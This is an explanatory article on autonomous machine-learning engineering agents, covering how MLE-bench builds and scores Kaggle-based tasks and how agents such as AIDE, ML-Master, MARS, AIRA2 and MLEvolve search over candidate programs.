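# Autonomous machine-learning engineering agents: how they search, remember and write code, and what MLE-bench shows

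## What these agents do and how MLE-bench scores them

Autonomous machine-learning engineering agents are software systems that work on machine-learning problems without human help. In each agent, a large language model writes a program that trains a predictive model. The system runs the program, returns the result to the language model and prompts it for a better program, repeating this until time runs out. Much of the published evidence on how well these agents perform comes from *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle.

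Kaggle hosts data science contests. Anthony Goldbloom and Ben Hamner founded it in 2010, and Google bought it in 2017 (Bönisch and Losaria, *Kaggle Chronicles*, 2025). The organizer of each contest posts a dataset, a question and a metric, which is a formula for scoring predictions. Teams then have a limited time to compete for prize money, recognition and medals, and a leaderboard ranks them by score.

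### One small task from start to finish

For Halloween 2017, Kaggle ran a contest called Spooky Author Identification. Entrants must predict whether Edgar Allan Poe, H. P. Lovecraft or Mary Shelley wrote a given sentence. The training file, train.csv, contains 19,579 sentences labeled with their authors. For each unlabeled sentence in test.csv, entrants submit a probability for each author.

The metric is logarithmic loss. The loss for each sentence is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the entrant gave to the true author. The score is the average loss over all sentences, and lower is better. An entrant who always gives each author a probability of one third scores 1.10. The metric penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A sentence's loss is 0.11 if the entrant gave the true author a probability of 0.9, but 4.6 if the probability was 0.01.

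The engineer first prepares the data. Most models need numbers as input, so the engineer turns each sentence into counts of its words (a "bag of words"), perhaps giving less weight to very common words. Then the engineer chooses a model. *Spooky Author Identification* (2025), a write-up of the task, pairs word counts with naive Bayes, a simple method that combines how typical each word is of each author. Needham (2018), in *Tensorflow*, adapted a bag-of-words model from a tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. The engineer then trains the model, which means adjusting the numbers inside it until its predictions fit the labelled sentences.

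A model can do very well on sentences it has already seen and badly on new ones. The engineer therefore keeps back part of the labelled data, say a fifth, trains on the rest and computes the loss on the part kept back, which is the validation score. The engineer can compute this score as often as time allows and uses it to make every decision about what to try next. The test score is the same metric on the test sentences, whose authors the engineer should never see, and it alone decides the result. The last step is to submit the test predictions by writing them to a file in the required format.

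### The loop

An agent does this work by trial and error. It has two parts. The backbone model is the language model that writes the code. The scaffold is everything else: the prompts, the tools for running code, the memory of earlier attempts and the rule for choosing what to do next. A developer can replace the backbone model without changing the scaffold.

AIDE, an open-source agent from the company Weco AI, has the simplest version of the loop, and most later agents build on it. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it step by step. The scaffold first prompts the backbone model to write a few complete programs from scratch. Each program is a candidate solution that prepares the data, trains a model, prints a validation score and writes predictions for the test set. The scaffold runs the candidate and collects the terminal output, including the error message if the program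 crashed. A language model then reads this output and returns the score and a flag for whether the run failed.

AIDE then follows its search policy, the rule for choosing which candidate to work on next. If a candidate failed, AIDE prompts the backbone model to repair it, up to a set number of times. Otherwise, it prompts the model to make a single change to the working candidate with the best validation score. Each way of making a new candidate is called an operator, and AIDE's operators are draft, debug and improve. When time is up, AIDE submits the candidate with the best validation score.

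In a hypothetical run on the spooky-author task, the agent's first program counts words and crashes on a misspelt column name. The repaired version reaches a validation loss of 0.50. Adding counts of short letter sequences lowers the loss to 0.46. The agent then tries a small neural network, which has a loss of 0.52, so it goes back to the 0.46 program and changes something else.

In Ko and colleagues' experiments on 17 MLE-bench tasks, plain AIDE executed about 145 programs in each eight-hour run. About 84% of them crashed, 13% finished cleanly, and 3% hit the time limit. The crashes took little time because a broken program usually stops within seconds, but the programs that hit the time limit used half of all execution time. These proportions surely depend on the backbone model, since Chan and colleagues, using the same AIDE scaffold, got a valid submission from 27% of attempts with Meta's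 Llama 3.1 405B and from 83% with OpenAI's o1-preview.

Other scaffolds leave more decisions to the backbone model. Chan and colleagues also tested two general-purpose scaffolds, MLAB and OpenHands, in which the model chooses actions from a set of tools. Both tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to use the full day. AIDE keeps prompting the model for improvements until time runs out or it has produced 500 candidates. Newer designs let the model choose its next step but don't let the run end early. In MLEvolver, the agent in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), the model reads short summaries of its past attempts and decides whether to refine, repair or start afresh.

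These agents are "unsupervised" in the sense that no person watches over or corrects the run. The term is unrelated to unsupervised learning, the branch of machine learning that looks for patterns in unlabeled data. For example, an agent can work unsupervised on the spooky-author task, which is a supervised learning problem because the training sentences are labeled with their authors' names.

Earlier efforts to automate this kind of work are known as AutoML (automated machine learning). In a typical AutoML system, a person lists model types and the settings allowed for each, such as the depth of a decision tree or the learning rate of a neural network, and an algorithm searches the combinations for the best validation score. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as having moved quickly from simple heuristics of this sort to autonomous agents. Agents still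 propose a solution, score it and try again, but they write ordinary code instead of choosing from a fixed list. They can therefore invent a new feature, clean up a corrupted column or combine models in a way that nobody specified beforehand. Their programs can also crash or compute their own validation score wrongly, which is much less likely when the options are fixed and tested.

### How MLE-bench is built

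Chan and colleagues, at OpenAI, started from 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions. They excluded community-run competitions, whose quality is less vetted, and reviewed the remaining 586 by hand. Each competition had to require skills that modern machine-learning engineers use, have a clear description, and use a metric that can be computed locally. They also avoided datasets widely used outside Kaggle. They selected 75 competitions, each screened by at least two machine-learning engineers, and set aside seven more for developers to practise on.

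The 75 tasks cover 15 problem categories and include image, text, audio and tabular data. Chan and colleagues graded each task by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. The 22 low-complexity tasks would take under two hours, the 38 medium ones two to ten hours, and the 15 high ones more than ten. Spooky Author Identification is a low-complexity task, while the Vesuvius Challenge, in which entrants look for traces of ink in scans of ancient scrolls, is rated high.

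Kaggle often keeps the answers to its test sets secret even after a contest closes. In those cases, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from the public training data, usually by setting aside a tenth of it. In the spooky-author task, an agent gets about 17,600 labelled sentences to learn from and is tested on about 1,960, compared with 8,392 in the original contest. The Vesuvius Challenge has only three labelled samples, so they used one as the test set. For a few contests, such as one on detecting insults in online comments, the real test answers were already public, so they kept the original split.

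Submissions are graded on the evaluator's own machine, using code Chan and colleagues wrote to implement each competition's metric. The code compares the agent's submission file with the hidden answers. During a run, the agent can use a local server to check the file's format any number of times, but the server never returns a score. The agent can therefore judge its solutions only by the validation scores it computes itself. The rules require a trained model to produce the predictions, so the agent may not label test items by hand. They also forbid looking up other people's solutions.

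By default, an agent gets 24 hours per competition on a machine with 36 virtual CPUs, 440 GB of memory and one Nvidia A10 GPU with 24 GB of its own memory. Because an agent's results vary between runs, evaluators run it independently on each competition at least three times, using different seeds, and report the mean with its standard error. One pass through all 75 competitions takes 1,800 GPU-hours. In the 2024 experiments, o1-preview with AIDE processed 127.5 million input tokens (word fragments) and generated 15 million output tokens per pass.

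Many developers depart from these defaults, which is allowed as long as they say so. Hambardzumyan and colleagues, for example, ran their agent on eight Nvidia H200s with 141 GB of memory each.

### From leaderboard rank to medal

MLE-bench grades a submission by where its score would have ranked on the competition's final human leaderboard. Kaggle keeps two leaderboards, a public one that entrants can see during the contest and a private one that determines the final order. Chan and colleagues use the private one because they found that entrants sometimes tuned their submissions to the public scores. They then apply Kaggle's medal rules, which depend on how many teams took part.

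| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus one place per 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus one place per 500 teams |

The spooky-author contest had 1,242 teams, so the last row applies. Bronze goes to the top 10% (rank 124 or better) and silver to the top 5% (rank 62 or better). Gold goes to the top 12, which is ten places plus one for each full 500 teams. An agent whose log loss would have ranked 100th among the human scores gets a bronze, while one that would have ranked 130th gets no medal.

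A bronze medal is much easier to earn in a small contest. The insult-detection contest had 50 teams, so an agent can earn bronze by ranking 20th, which means beating only about 60% of the teams.

### Medal rate, percentile rank and the smaller subsets

MLE-bench's main score is the medal rate, the share of attempts that earn a bronze or better. An attempt that crashes and submits nothing counts the same as one that just misses bronze. Running 75 competitions with three seeds each gives 225 attempts, so each medal adds 0.44 percentage points. The best agent in the 2024 paper reached 16.9%. Chan and colleagues intended high scores to be hard to reach, and they note that only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions.

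Percentile rank is the main alternative. It gives the share of human leaderboard entries that a submission beats, which Hambardzumyan and colleagues compute as

P = 100 × (N − R) / (N − 1)

where N is the number of entries and R the submission's rank. The agent in 100th place among 1,242 teams has a percentile rank of 92.0, and the one in 130th place has 89.6. The two submissions are nearly as good as each other, and the percentile rank reflects that, while the medal rate counts one as a success and the other as a failure.

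Medal counts can hide differences between agents, especially where medals are rare. Ko and colleagues graded 306 final submissions from six versions of their agent, and no submission won a medal on nine of the 17 tasks. On one of those nine, Spooky Author Identification, the six versions' average percentile ranks still ranged from 40 to 55. Ranking agents by golds can also reverse their order by mean percentile rank. Plain AIDE won gold in 11.8% of its attempts, twice the rate of a version that merges several candidate programs into one, but the merging version had a higher mean percentile rank (47.2 against 36.9) and produced a valid submission far more often. Each agent made 51 attempts, so the difference in golds is only three medals, which is weak evidence for preferring either one.

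Percentile rank also has a weakness, because small differences in score can change it greatly on crowded leaderboards. On a task about converting written English into its spoken form, Ko and colleagues found that an accuracy of 0.964 is at the 6th percentile and 0.990 is at the 47th. In a contest to spot cacti in aerial photographs, 150 of the 1,221 teams have a perfect score. Bronze requires rank 122, so any imperfect score wins no medal, and a score of 0.99996 is at the 87.7th percentile. Averaging over many tasks reduces these effects. Percentile rank is still better for comparing two agents, while medal rate is more useful for measuring how often an agent gets near the top of a human field.

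Because the full benchmark is expensive to run, many studies use only part of it. MLE-bench Lite consists of the 22 low-complexity competitions. Running each one with three seeds gives 66 attempts, so a single medal changes the medal rate by 1.5 percentage points. Lite scores tend to be much higher than scores on all 75 competitions because the tasks are easier. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* reports a medal rate of 72.7% for MLEvolver, which means medals in 16 of the 22 Lite competitions. Some studies use even fewer tasks, such as Ko and colleagues, who dropped five Lite tasks on which their agents rarely made progress. This makes their averages higher than they would be on all 22.

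MLE-bench-30 is a different selection of 30 competitions, which Hambardzumyan and colleagues trace to the system card OpenAI released with GPT-5. It has 5 low-complexity, 20 medium-complexity and 5 high-complexity tasks. Low-complexity tasks make up a sixth of it, compared with nearly a third of the full benchmark, so its tasks tend to be harder than those in Lite or the full benchmark.

### Why the human comparison is only approximate

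A bronze on MLE-bench means that the agent's submission would have earned bronze in the contest if it had scored the same there. The benchmark's conditions differ from the contest's, and some differences make a medal easier to earn while others make it harder.

The human scores come from Kaggle's original test set, but the agent's score comes from a rebuilt one that is often smaller. Chan and colleagues checked that sample submissions score about the same on both, and they expect the scores to be comparable "especially on average". That seems right for random error, which should mostly cancel out over 75 tasks. On a single task with a crowded leaderboard, though, a slightly easier or harder test set could shift an agent by hundreds of places.

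Other differences give agents a net advantage over the original entrants. Agents have newer tools. Entrants in the 2017 spooky-author competition could not use BERT, a pretrained language model that Google released a year later and that any agent can now load in a few lines of code. Chan and colleagues allowed for this when they graded each task's complexity by how long it would take an engineer today, but MLE-bench still scores agents against the original leaderboards. The backbone model may also have been trained on public discussions of the winning solutions.

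Some conditions favour the human competitors. They often had weeks or months, while the agent has a day. They could submit up to five times a day on Kaggle and see each score on the public leaderboard, feedback the agent doesn't get in MLE-bench. They could also use their own hardware. The agent has slightly less training data in competitions where the new test set was taken from the original training set.

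The meaning of a Kaggle ranking also depends on who competed. Competitors range from specialists to learners such as Needham, who was working through TensorFlow tutorials and wanted to see whether they would lead to a submission. Beating half of such a field is therefore a modest achievement for a professional engineer, though beating 99% of it is a serious one.

In 2024, o1-preview averaged seven gold medals per pass through MLE-bench, and Kaggle gives the title of Grandmaster to people with five. Chan and colleagues mention this comparison but qualify it, because MLE-bench altered the datasets and grading, o1-preview had newer technology than the original contestants, and some of the 75 contests never awarded medals.

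## Searching over programs with trees and populations

An agent's search policy determines how it uses a limited number of experiments. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that when training is slow, an agent that runs one program at a time can test only about 1 to 20 candidates a day, so a few poor choices can use up much of the run. AIDE's policy is the simplest, and many later designs try to correct its weaknesses.

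### AIDE's greedy tree

*AIDE* (AI-Driven Exploration; Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) treats machine-learning engineering as an optimization problem in which the agent searches the space of possible programs for the one with the best score. A program's score depends only on the program, not on the conversation that led to it, so the agent can return to any earlier program and continue from there. Many general-purpose agents instead keep a growing record of everything they have done and feed it back to the language model at every step. That record eventually fills the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once.

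AIDE has five components. The solution tree stores every program with its score and links each one to the program it came from. The evaluator runs a program and returns the score. The search policy picks which program to work on next. The summarization operator condenses the tree into notes on what each attempt changed and how it scored. The coding operator uses these notes to turn the chosen program into a new one. At the start of a run the chosen program is empty, so the coding operator writes a draft from scratch.

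AIDE's search policy is a fixed rule in the scaffold, not a choice made by the language model. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule with the settings used in its study of AIDE's runs. AIDE first writes five drafts. On every later turn, it chooses at random between repairing and improving. To repair, it picks a random failed program that has no descendants yet and is not too deep in the tree. To improve, it picks the best working program. The run ends after 30 programs.

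AIDE limits each improvement to a single change so that any difference in the score comes from that change. A repair is supposed to fix the error and leave the approach alone. In one run that Wang and colleagues recorded, a program crashed because it used XGBRegressor, a model from a library that was not installed. AIDE's repair replaced it with GradientBoostingRegressor, a similar model that was available.

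The table below follows an invented run on the spooky-author task, with two drafts instead of five. A lower loss is better.

| Program | Built from | Operator | What it does | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | draft | Word counts with naive Bayes | 0.48 |
| 2 | – | draft | Small pretrained language model, trained for one pass over the data | Crash (out of GPU memory) |
| 3 | 2 | debug | Same model, fed fewer sentences at a time | 0.55 |
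| 4 | 1 | improve | Adds counts of word pairs | 0.45 |
| 5 | 4 | improve | Gives common words less weight | 0.44 |
| 6 | 5 | improve | Drops rare words | 0.46 |
| 7 | 5 | improve | Counts punctuation marks as words | 0.43 |

After the repair, AIDE has two working programs and improves the better one, program 1. Program 6 is worse than its parent, so AIDE goes back to program 5 and tries something else. If time runs out at this point, it submits program 7.

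The language model in program 3 has made only one pass over the training sentences. Two more might bring its loss down to 0.35, but AIDE won't try this, because it only improves the best program in the tree and program 3 is never the best. Instead, AIDE keeps making ever smaller refinements to the word counts. If no change to program 7 helps, AIDE will still return to it every time, however many of its descendants have failed. This is the usual weakness of a greedy search, which always takes the option that looks best now. AIDE's only deliberate variety comes from the opening drafts, so an approach that scores poorly at first gets only one attempt.

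### Policies and operators

How AIDE chooses which program to work on and how it changes that program are separate design decisions. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) based AIRA-dojo, a software framework for building and testing agents, on this separation. They describe an agent as a search policy, which chooses the program, plus a set of operators, which change it. They noted that published agents differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what helps.

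Their full definition consists of a fitness function that estimates how good each candidate is, a selection policy that picks one or more candidates to work on, a set of operators, an operator policy that decides which operators to apply, and a rule for when to stop. In these terms, AIDE combines a greedy selection policy with the operators draft, debug and improve, plus a memory operator that does the summarizing. Its fitness function is five-fold cross-validation, in which the program splits the labelled data into five parts, trains five times, leaving out a different part each time, and averages the scores on the parts left out. To match the MLE-bench experiments, Toledo and colleagues replaced the random choice between repairing and improving with a rule that always repairs first.

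Because the parts are separate, a developer can replace one and keep the rest. When Toledo and colleagues used AIDE's operators with more elaborate search policies, the medal rate barely changed. The policies described below can therefore help only as much as the operators allow. Choosing a promising program to improve helps little if the language model generates the same weak change every time.

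### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) divides effort between branches that have done well and branches that the search has hardly tried. It is best known from programs that play games. Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MARS*, break each round into four steps:

1. **Selection.** Start at the root of the tree and keep moving to the most promising child, until reaching a candidate that has room for another child.
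2. **Expansion.** Apply an operator to that candidate to make a new one.
3. **Simulation.** In a game, the computer plays on from the new position, often with random moves, to see who wins. A machine-learning agent runs the new program and converts its validation score into a reward.
4. **Backpropagation.** Add one visit to the new candidate and to each of its ancestors, and update their mean rewards.

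The last step only updates a running average. The new mean is the old mean plus (reward − old mean) / visits, where the visit count includes the latest visit.

"Most promising" in the first step means having the highest UCT value, short for upper confidence bound for trees. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published the rule in 2006, and agents use slightly different versions of it. The version in *MLEvolve* (2026) is, apart from a tiny term that prevents division by zero,

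UCT = Q + c × √( ln(N + 1) / n )

where Q is the child's mean reward, n is the child's number of visits, N is its parent's number of visits, and c is the exploration constant. The first term favours children whose descendants have done well. The second favours children with few visits. It shrinks each time the search visits the child and grows slowly while the search is busy elsewhere, so even a child with a poor record eventually gets another turn.

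In the spooky-author run, suppose that MCTS takes over after program 6. The root has 7 visits, one of its own and one for each program. Child A, the start of the word-count branch, has 4 visits, and child B, the start of the language-model branch, has 2. Suppose also that the reward formula gives credit for successful repairs as well as for good scores, and that the mean rewards are 1.4 for A and 1.0 for B. The natural logarithm of 7 + 1 is 2.079. With an exploration constant of 1.414 (the square root of 2), the values are

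A: 1.4 + 1.414 × √(2.079 / 4) = 2.42

B: 1.0 + 1.414 × √(2.079 / 2) = 2.44

The search goes to B by a small margin, so program 7 can be the language model with more training, which greedy AIDE never reached. With a constant of 0.5, A scores 1.76 and B scores 1.51, so the search stays with A, the word counts. The two scores are equal when the constant is about 1.34.

If program 7 earns a reward of 2.5, B's mean rises to 1.5 and its UCT value to 2.71. A's UCT value is 2.45, so the search continues with B, the language-model branch. If program 7 earns only 0.4, B's UCT value falls to 2.01 and the search returns to A, the word-count branch.

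The constant's effect depends on the scale of the rewards. On a task where every decent program scores between 0.980 and 0.985, a constant of 1.414 would outweigh the differences in quality, and the search would visit all branches about equally. Toledo and colleagues therefore rescale scores to between 0 and 1, using the worst and best scores seen so far in the run, and set the constant to 0.25. MLEvolve changes its constant during the run.

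MCTS puts its extra effort into branches that look worse, many of which turn out to be worse. This takes little time in a board game, where a computer can simulate thousands of games, but here each visit may take an hour of training. In Toledo and colleagues' version, every expansion creates five children. An agent limited to 20 candidates gets only four expansions, including the opening drafts, so the formula has very few results to use in choosing a branch.

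Ranking branches by average reward also suits games better than program search. A game player wants the move that does best on average, whereas an agent submits only its best program. A branch with rewards of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has a mean of 0.3, so it ranks below a branch whose four programs all earned 0.4, even though the first branch contains the best program.

### ML-Master and MARS

Designers who use MCTS must choose a reward and decide when to abandon a branch. ML-Master, an agent from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, uses a very coarse reward (Liu, Cai and colleagues, *ML-Master*, 2025). A program that crashes gets −1. A working program gets one point for beating the best score so far, one for fixing a fault in its parent, and one for completing a round of improvement. In the spooky-author run, program 3 would get a point for repairing the crash, even though its loss is worse than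 program 1's.

This kind of reward works the same way for any metric, so it needs no rescaling. But a new best score earns one point however large the improvement, so the search can't distinguish branches that make large gains from those that make small ones.

ML-Master stops trying to improve a candidate after more than three failed attempts. An attempt succeeds only if it improves on the best ancestor's score by at least 0.001. ML-Master also abandons a line of programs after more than 20 consecutive repairs. The first rule addresses AIDE's tendency to return to the same program indefinitely.

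The agent uses three workers to search in parallel. They first expand the root together, then start on separate branches with the highest UCT values. When a worker finishes its branch, it returns to the root and takes the best branch that no other worker is using. This prevents duplicated work but can send a worker to a mediocre branch because the good ones are occupied.

MARS, the agent that Chen and colleagues built at Google Cloud, also takes the running time of each program into account. They point out that a program that improves accuracy by 0.1% but takes ten hours to train instead of one is often useless in practice, yet an ordinary search would prefer it. Their reward is

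R = G × (t / L)^w

where G is the score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, t is the program's running time, L is the time limit for a program, and w is a penalty weight, which they set to −0.07. Because w is negative, a shorter time gives a larger reward. The effect is mild. Of two equally accurate programs, one that takes an hour gets about 10% more reward than one that takes four.

If the weight is too negative, a fast program can outscore a better one. For example, with a time limit of four hours, an excellent program that uses all of it (G = 1) would earn a reward of 1.00 at either −0.07 or −0.15. A mediocre program that finishes in a minute (G = 0.5) would earn 0.73 at −0.07 but 1.14 at −0.15. Chen and colleagues tried −0.15 and found that the search came to favour trivial, fast programs.

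With the time penalty, 19.5% of new candidates beat the best validation score so far, compared with 16.1% without it. The margins of error are 1.5 and 1.3 points, so the benefit is likely but not certain. Either way, about four out of five candidates produced no new best. Some of these surely helped later candidates, but the figure roughly indicates how much of a day's computing goes into programs the agent will never submit.

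MARS restricts when the search tree can widen. A working candidate can have two children, after which the search must move down to one of them. If a candidate crashes, MARS immediately tries to repair it, up to ten times. The root accepts a new draft only if it has no children yet, if the best score has not improved for a set number of working candidates, or if the search reaches a dead end. The first draft uses the lightest of several model types that the agent has looked up, and later drafts become more elaborate. MARS therefore adds drafts only when progress stalls, while AIDE writes all its drafts at the beginning, before it has learned anything about the task. The drawback is that MARS can stay with a poor first approach for a long time if it keeps improving slightly.

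### Evolving a population

In a plain search tree, each candidate has one parent, so the agent cannot directly combine good ideas from different branches. Some tree searches, including MLEvolve's, add reference links between branches for this purpose. Evolutionary search allows a candidate to have two parents. The agent keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly picks parents from it, favouring the better ones. To produce a new candidate, mutation changes one parent and crossover combines two. On the spooky-author task, a crossover of programs 3 and 7 might average the predictions of the language model and the word-count model.

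Toledo and colleagues' evolutionary agent picks parents in proportion to their rescaled scores, then replaces the weakest members of the population with new candidates. One very bad program can distort this selection. If the scores are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.10, rescaling turns the first two into 1.00 and 0.97, so the agent picks them almost equally often.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues avoid the problem in AIRA2, the successor to that agent, by using only the order of the candidates. The probability of picking the candidate with rank r is

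p(r) = (N − r + 1)^(1/T) / S

where N is the size of the population, rank 1 is the best, and S is the sum of the numerator over all N candidates, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature. A low temperature makes the choice greedier and a high one makes it more even.

For example, with ten candidates and a temperature of 0.2, the exponent is 5. The best candidate has a weight of 10⁵, or 100,000, the second has 9⁵, or 59,049, and all ten add up to 220,825. The agent therefore picks the best about 45% of the time, the second about 27%, and one of the bottom five 2%. At a temperature of 1, it picks the best 18% of the time and one of the bottom five 27%. The best candidate's chance also falls as the population grows, to only about 6% with 100 candidates at a temperature of 0.2.

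AIRA2's other main change is to run experiments using steady-state evolution. Whenever a worker becomes free, a central program picks one or two parents from the current population and gives the worker a new job. A generational search instead waits for a whole batch of candidates to finish before it picks parents for the next batch. Hambardzumyan and colleagues used eight workers, each with its own GPU. Each worker is a small agent that can inspect the data, run trial experiments and fix errors before it submits a candidate, so some jobs take far longer than others. A separate evaluation then scores the candidate using labels the workers can't see.

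Suppose eight workers each start a job, and seven of the jobs take an hour while the eighth takes six. A generational search, which starts new jobs only after all eight finish, gets eight results in six hours. A steady-state search, which gives each worker a new job as soon as it is free, gets 43 if the seven fast workers keep receiving one-hour jobs. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that eight GPUs ran about eight times as many experiments as one.

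Because workers never wait for each other, a program that trains quickly gets its score early and can become a parent early, while a slow one may still be running when faster ones already have several descendants. This probably favours fast approaches, even though AIRA2's formula has no time penalty. Assigning one GPU to each worker is also wasteful on tasks that don't need one, such as counting words for naive Bayes.

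Rank-based selection also doesn't account for how often the agent has already used a parent, whereas UCT counts visits and ML-Master limits failed improvements. With a small population and a low temperature, AIRA2 can keep mutating a program that can't be improved further. This problem is milder than AIDE's because AIRA2 still sometimes selects other candidates.

### Islands, grids and planned mutations

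A population can also lose its variety. Once one approach is ahead, its descendants are selected most often and gradually fill the population, so crossover only combines near-copies. Two systems from the Chinese technology company Baidu try to prevent this by keeping several separate populations, called islands.

*The FM Agent* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that begins with a "cold start", in which several differently configured agents write the first programs. FM Agent then groups these programs by similarity and assigns the groups to islands. Each island evolves separately through mutation and crossover, and the islands occasionally exchange programs. Within an island, FM Agent monitors how varied the programs are and adjusts how strongly it favours the best ones. A separate elite pool preserves the top programs, so the search can experiment without losing them. One set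 of workers writes programs while another tests them, so neither has to wait for the other. Human experts can also steer the search through an optional module, in which case the run has human supervision.

*LoongFlow* (Wan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) connects its islands in a ring and copies the best programs to neighbouring islands when the difference in diversity between them is large enough. It also arranges each island's programs in a grid, using a technique from evolutionary computing called MAP-Elites. The axes are simple properties of the code, such as its length and the number of paths through it. Each cell keeps only the best program of its kind, so a long, complicated program doesn't have to compete with a short one. This protects unpolished programs that may lead to better ones. However, length and complexity are only rough signs of a different approach, because two programs that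 are far apart in the grid can still train the same model.

To pick a parent, LoongFlow gives each program a weight of e^(R/τ), where R is its score and τ is a temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, a program that scores 0.01 higher than another is about 11% more likely to become a parent. At a temperature of 0.01, it is 2.7 times as likely. LoongFlow raises the temperature when an island's programs become too alike, which gives weaker programs a better chance.

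Wan and colleagues mainly criticize how earlier evolutionary systems mutate programs. They argue that if the language model simply makes some change to the parent, the search becomes a "random walk" and repeats mistakes, because nothing records why a change failed. LoongFlow splits each mutation into three stages. A planner reads the plans and results of the parent's ancestors and writes a plan for the next change. An executor turns the plan into code and catches simple errors, such as typos, before the slow evaluation. A summarizer then compares the plan with the result and writes advice for later planners. The extra calls to the language model are worthwhile when a training run takes hours but not when it takes seconds, because a fast search loses little time on bad ideas.

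### Leaving the choice to the model

All these systems use a formula or a fixed rule to decide where to search next. *ScienceFlow* (2026), a newer design from Huawei, gives that decision to the language model. The agent writes and runs code freely, and each time it produces a result, the scaffold saves the whole working folder, including trained models and intermediate data. When the model stops calling tools or its context window is nearly full, it must choose whether to resume from the current state or any saved one, and whether to extend that line of work or change direction.

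The model can base this choice on information that UCT ignores, such as why an experiment failed or how much time is left. Restoring a saved folder also lets the agent continue from a trained model without training it again. A separate controller can pause or stop jobs based on the available hardware and whether the work is making progress.

But this design doesn't guarantee that a neglected approach will be tried again. UCT would eventually return to the language model in the spooky-author run, because the exploration term for that approach keeps growing. ScienceFlow would return to it only if the backbone model judged, from its notes, that a loss of 0.55 after one pass over the data made it worth revisiting.

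## Graph search across branches

In a search tree, a candidate inherits code only from its own ancestors. Suppose that in the spooky-author run the word-count branch reaches its best loss by counting punctuation marks, while the first program in the language-model branch deletes all punctuation before training. Every later program in the language-model branch will keep deleting it unless the backbone model happens to remove that step, even though the word-count branch has already shown that punctuation helps.

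Few agents isolate their branches completely. AIDE's prompts include notes on earlier attempts from the whole tree, so the backbone model can read, for example, that punctuation counts lowered the loss. But a short note is much less useful than working code, especially when a gain depends on several settings at once. *AutoMLGen* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes another problem with keeping to a tree: the agent reacts mainly to the result of the latest parent and doesn't look for patterns across a whole line of attempts. To address both problems, it uses a version of Monte Carlo graph search (MCGS), a name already used for a different technique.

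### The classical version merges identical states

In chess, different move orders can lead to the same position. An ordinary tree search stores and analyses that position separately for each order. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (Czech, Korus and Kersting, 2020) describes a program that stores it as a single node with several parents. The program computes a key from each position and the number of moves played. If the key already exists, the program links to the existing node. Including the move count prevents loops. In chess and a variant called crazyhouse, merging duplicate nodes reduced memory use by 30% to 70%, depending on the position.

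Merging positions makes it harder to pass results back up. Updating only the path just followed leaves a position's other parents with outdated values, but the work grows quickly if the search updates every path. Czech and colleagues store one value on the node and another on each link into it. When the two differ by more than 0.01, the search stops there and passes up a correction, which avoids a neural network evaluation.

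More recent systems merge states outside board games. *RL4RLA* (2026) describes a program that discovers linear algebra algorithms by inserting one operation at a time. Three different operations can be inserted in six orders, so a tree needs 16 nodes to hold all the partial algorithms, including the empty one, while a merged graph needs eight. The program removes code that has no effect, merges partial algorithms that then match exactly, and sends credit back along every path. *Aristotle* (2025) applies the same idea to mathematical proofs in the language Lean, merging proof states with the same goals, assumptions and variable names.

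Merging helps when identical states come up often and are easy to recognise. But language models almost never write two identical training scripts, and it is hard to tell from the code alone whether two different scripts will perform equally well. *MLEvolve* explains that the newer version of MCGS therefore keeps every node as a separate candidate instead of merging them, and uses the graph's extra links to carry information between nodes.

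### Primary and reference edges

AutoMLGen, from October 2025, was the first agent with this design. MLEvolve, from June 2026, is its successor and comes from the same group at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and East China Normal University. (MLEvolver, the agent in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, is a different system.)

Both agents connect candidates with two kinds of link. A primary edge runs from a parent to the candidate built from it. A reference edge runs to the new candidate from any other candidate whose plan, code or results the backbone model saw while writing it. In symbols,

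new candidate = o(v, R)

where o is the operator, v is the parent and R is the set of reference candidates. The primary edges alone form an ordinary search tree, so if R is always empty, the method is plain MCTS.

*MLEvolve* gives the default settings. A run starts with three drafts and works on three branches in parallel. Plain drafting can raise the number of branches to five, and combining existing branches can add two more. The run ends after 12 hours or 500 steps. The agent has four ways to expand the graph:

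| Expansion | Reference candidates | When MLEvolve uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | By default, to draft, improve or debug |
| Own-branch history | The parent's nearest ancestors in the same branch | After three expansions in a row without a new best score in the branch |
| Cross-branch reference | The best candidates across all branches | When a branch is stuck later in the run and other branches have strong solutions |
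| Multi-branch aggregation | The best lines of work from several branches | After six steps without a new best score overall |

The own-branch history includes both failures and successes, so that the backbone model can identify which kinds of change have stopped working. Cross-branch reference resembles crossover in evolutionary search, but the two sources have unequal roles, since the new program stays in its parent's branch and is normally an edited version of the parent's code. Aggregation instead attaches its new program to the root, starting a new branch. In AutoMLGen, each of these expansions can draw on up to seven earlier solutions or lines of work.

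The triggers could fire often. If each step had an independent one-in-five chance of setting a new best score, six steps in a row would contain no new best 26% of the time. Because the triggers count steps and not hours, their timing also depends on how long the task's programs take to train. With programs that train in a minute, MLEvolve could create both of its aggregated branches before the other branches had much worth combining. If each program takes an hour, six steps spread across three parallel branches take about two hours.

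### Rewards and credit

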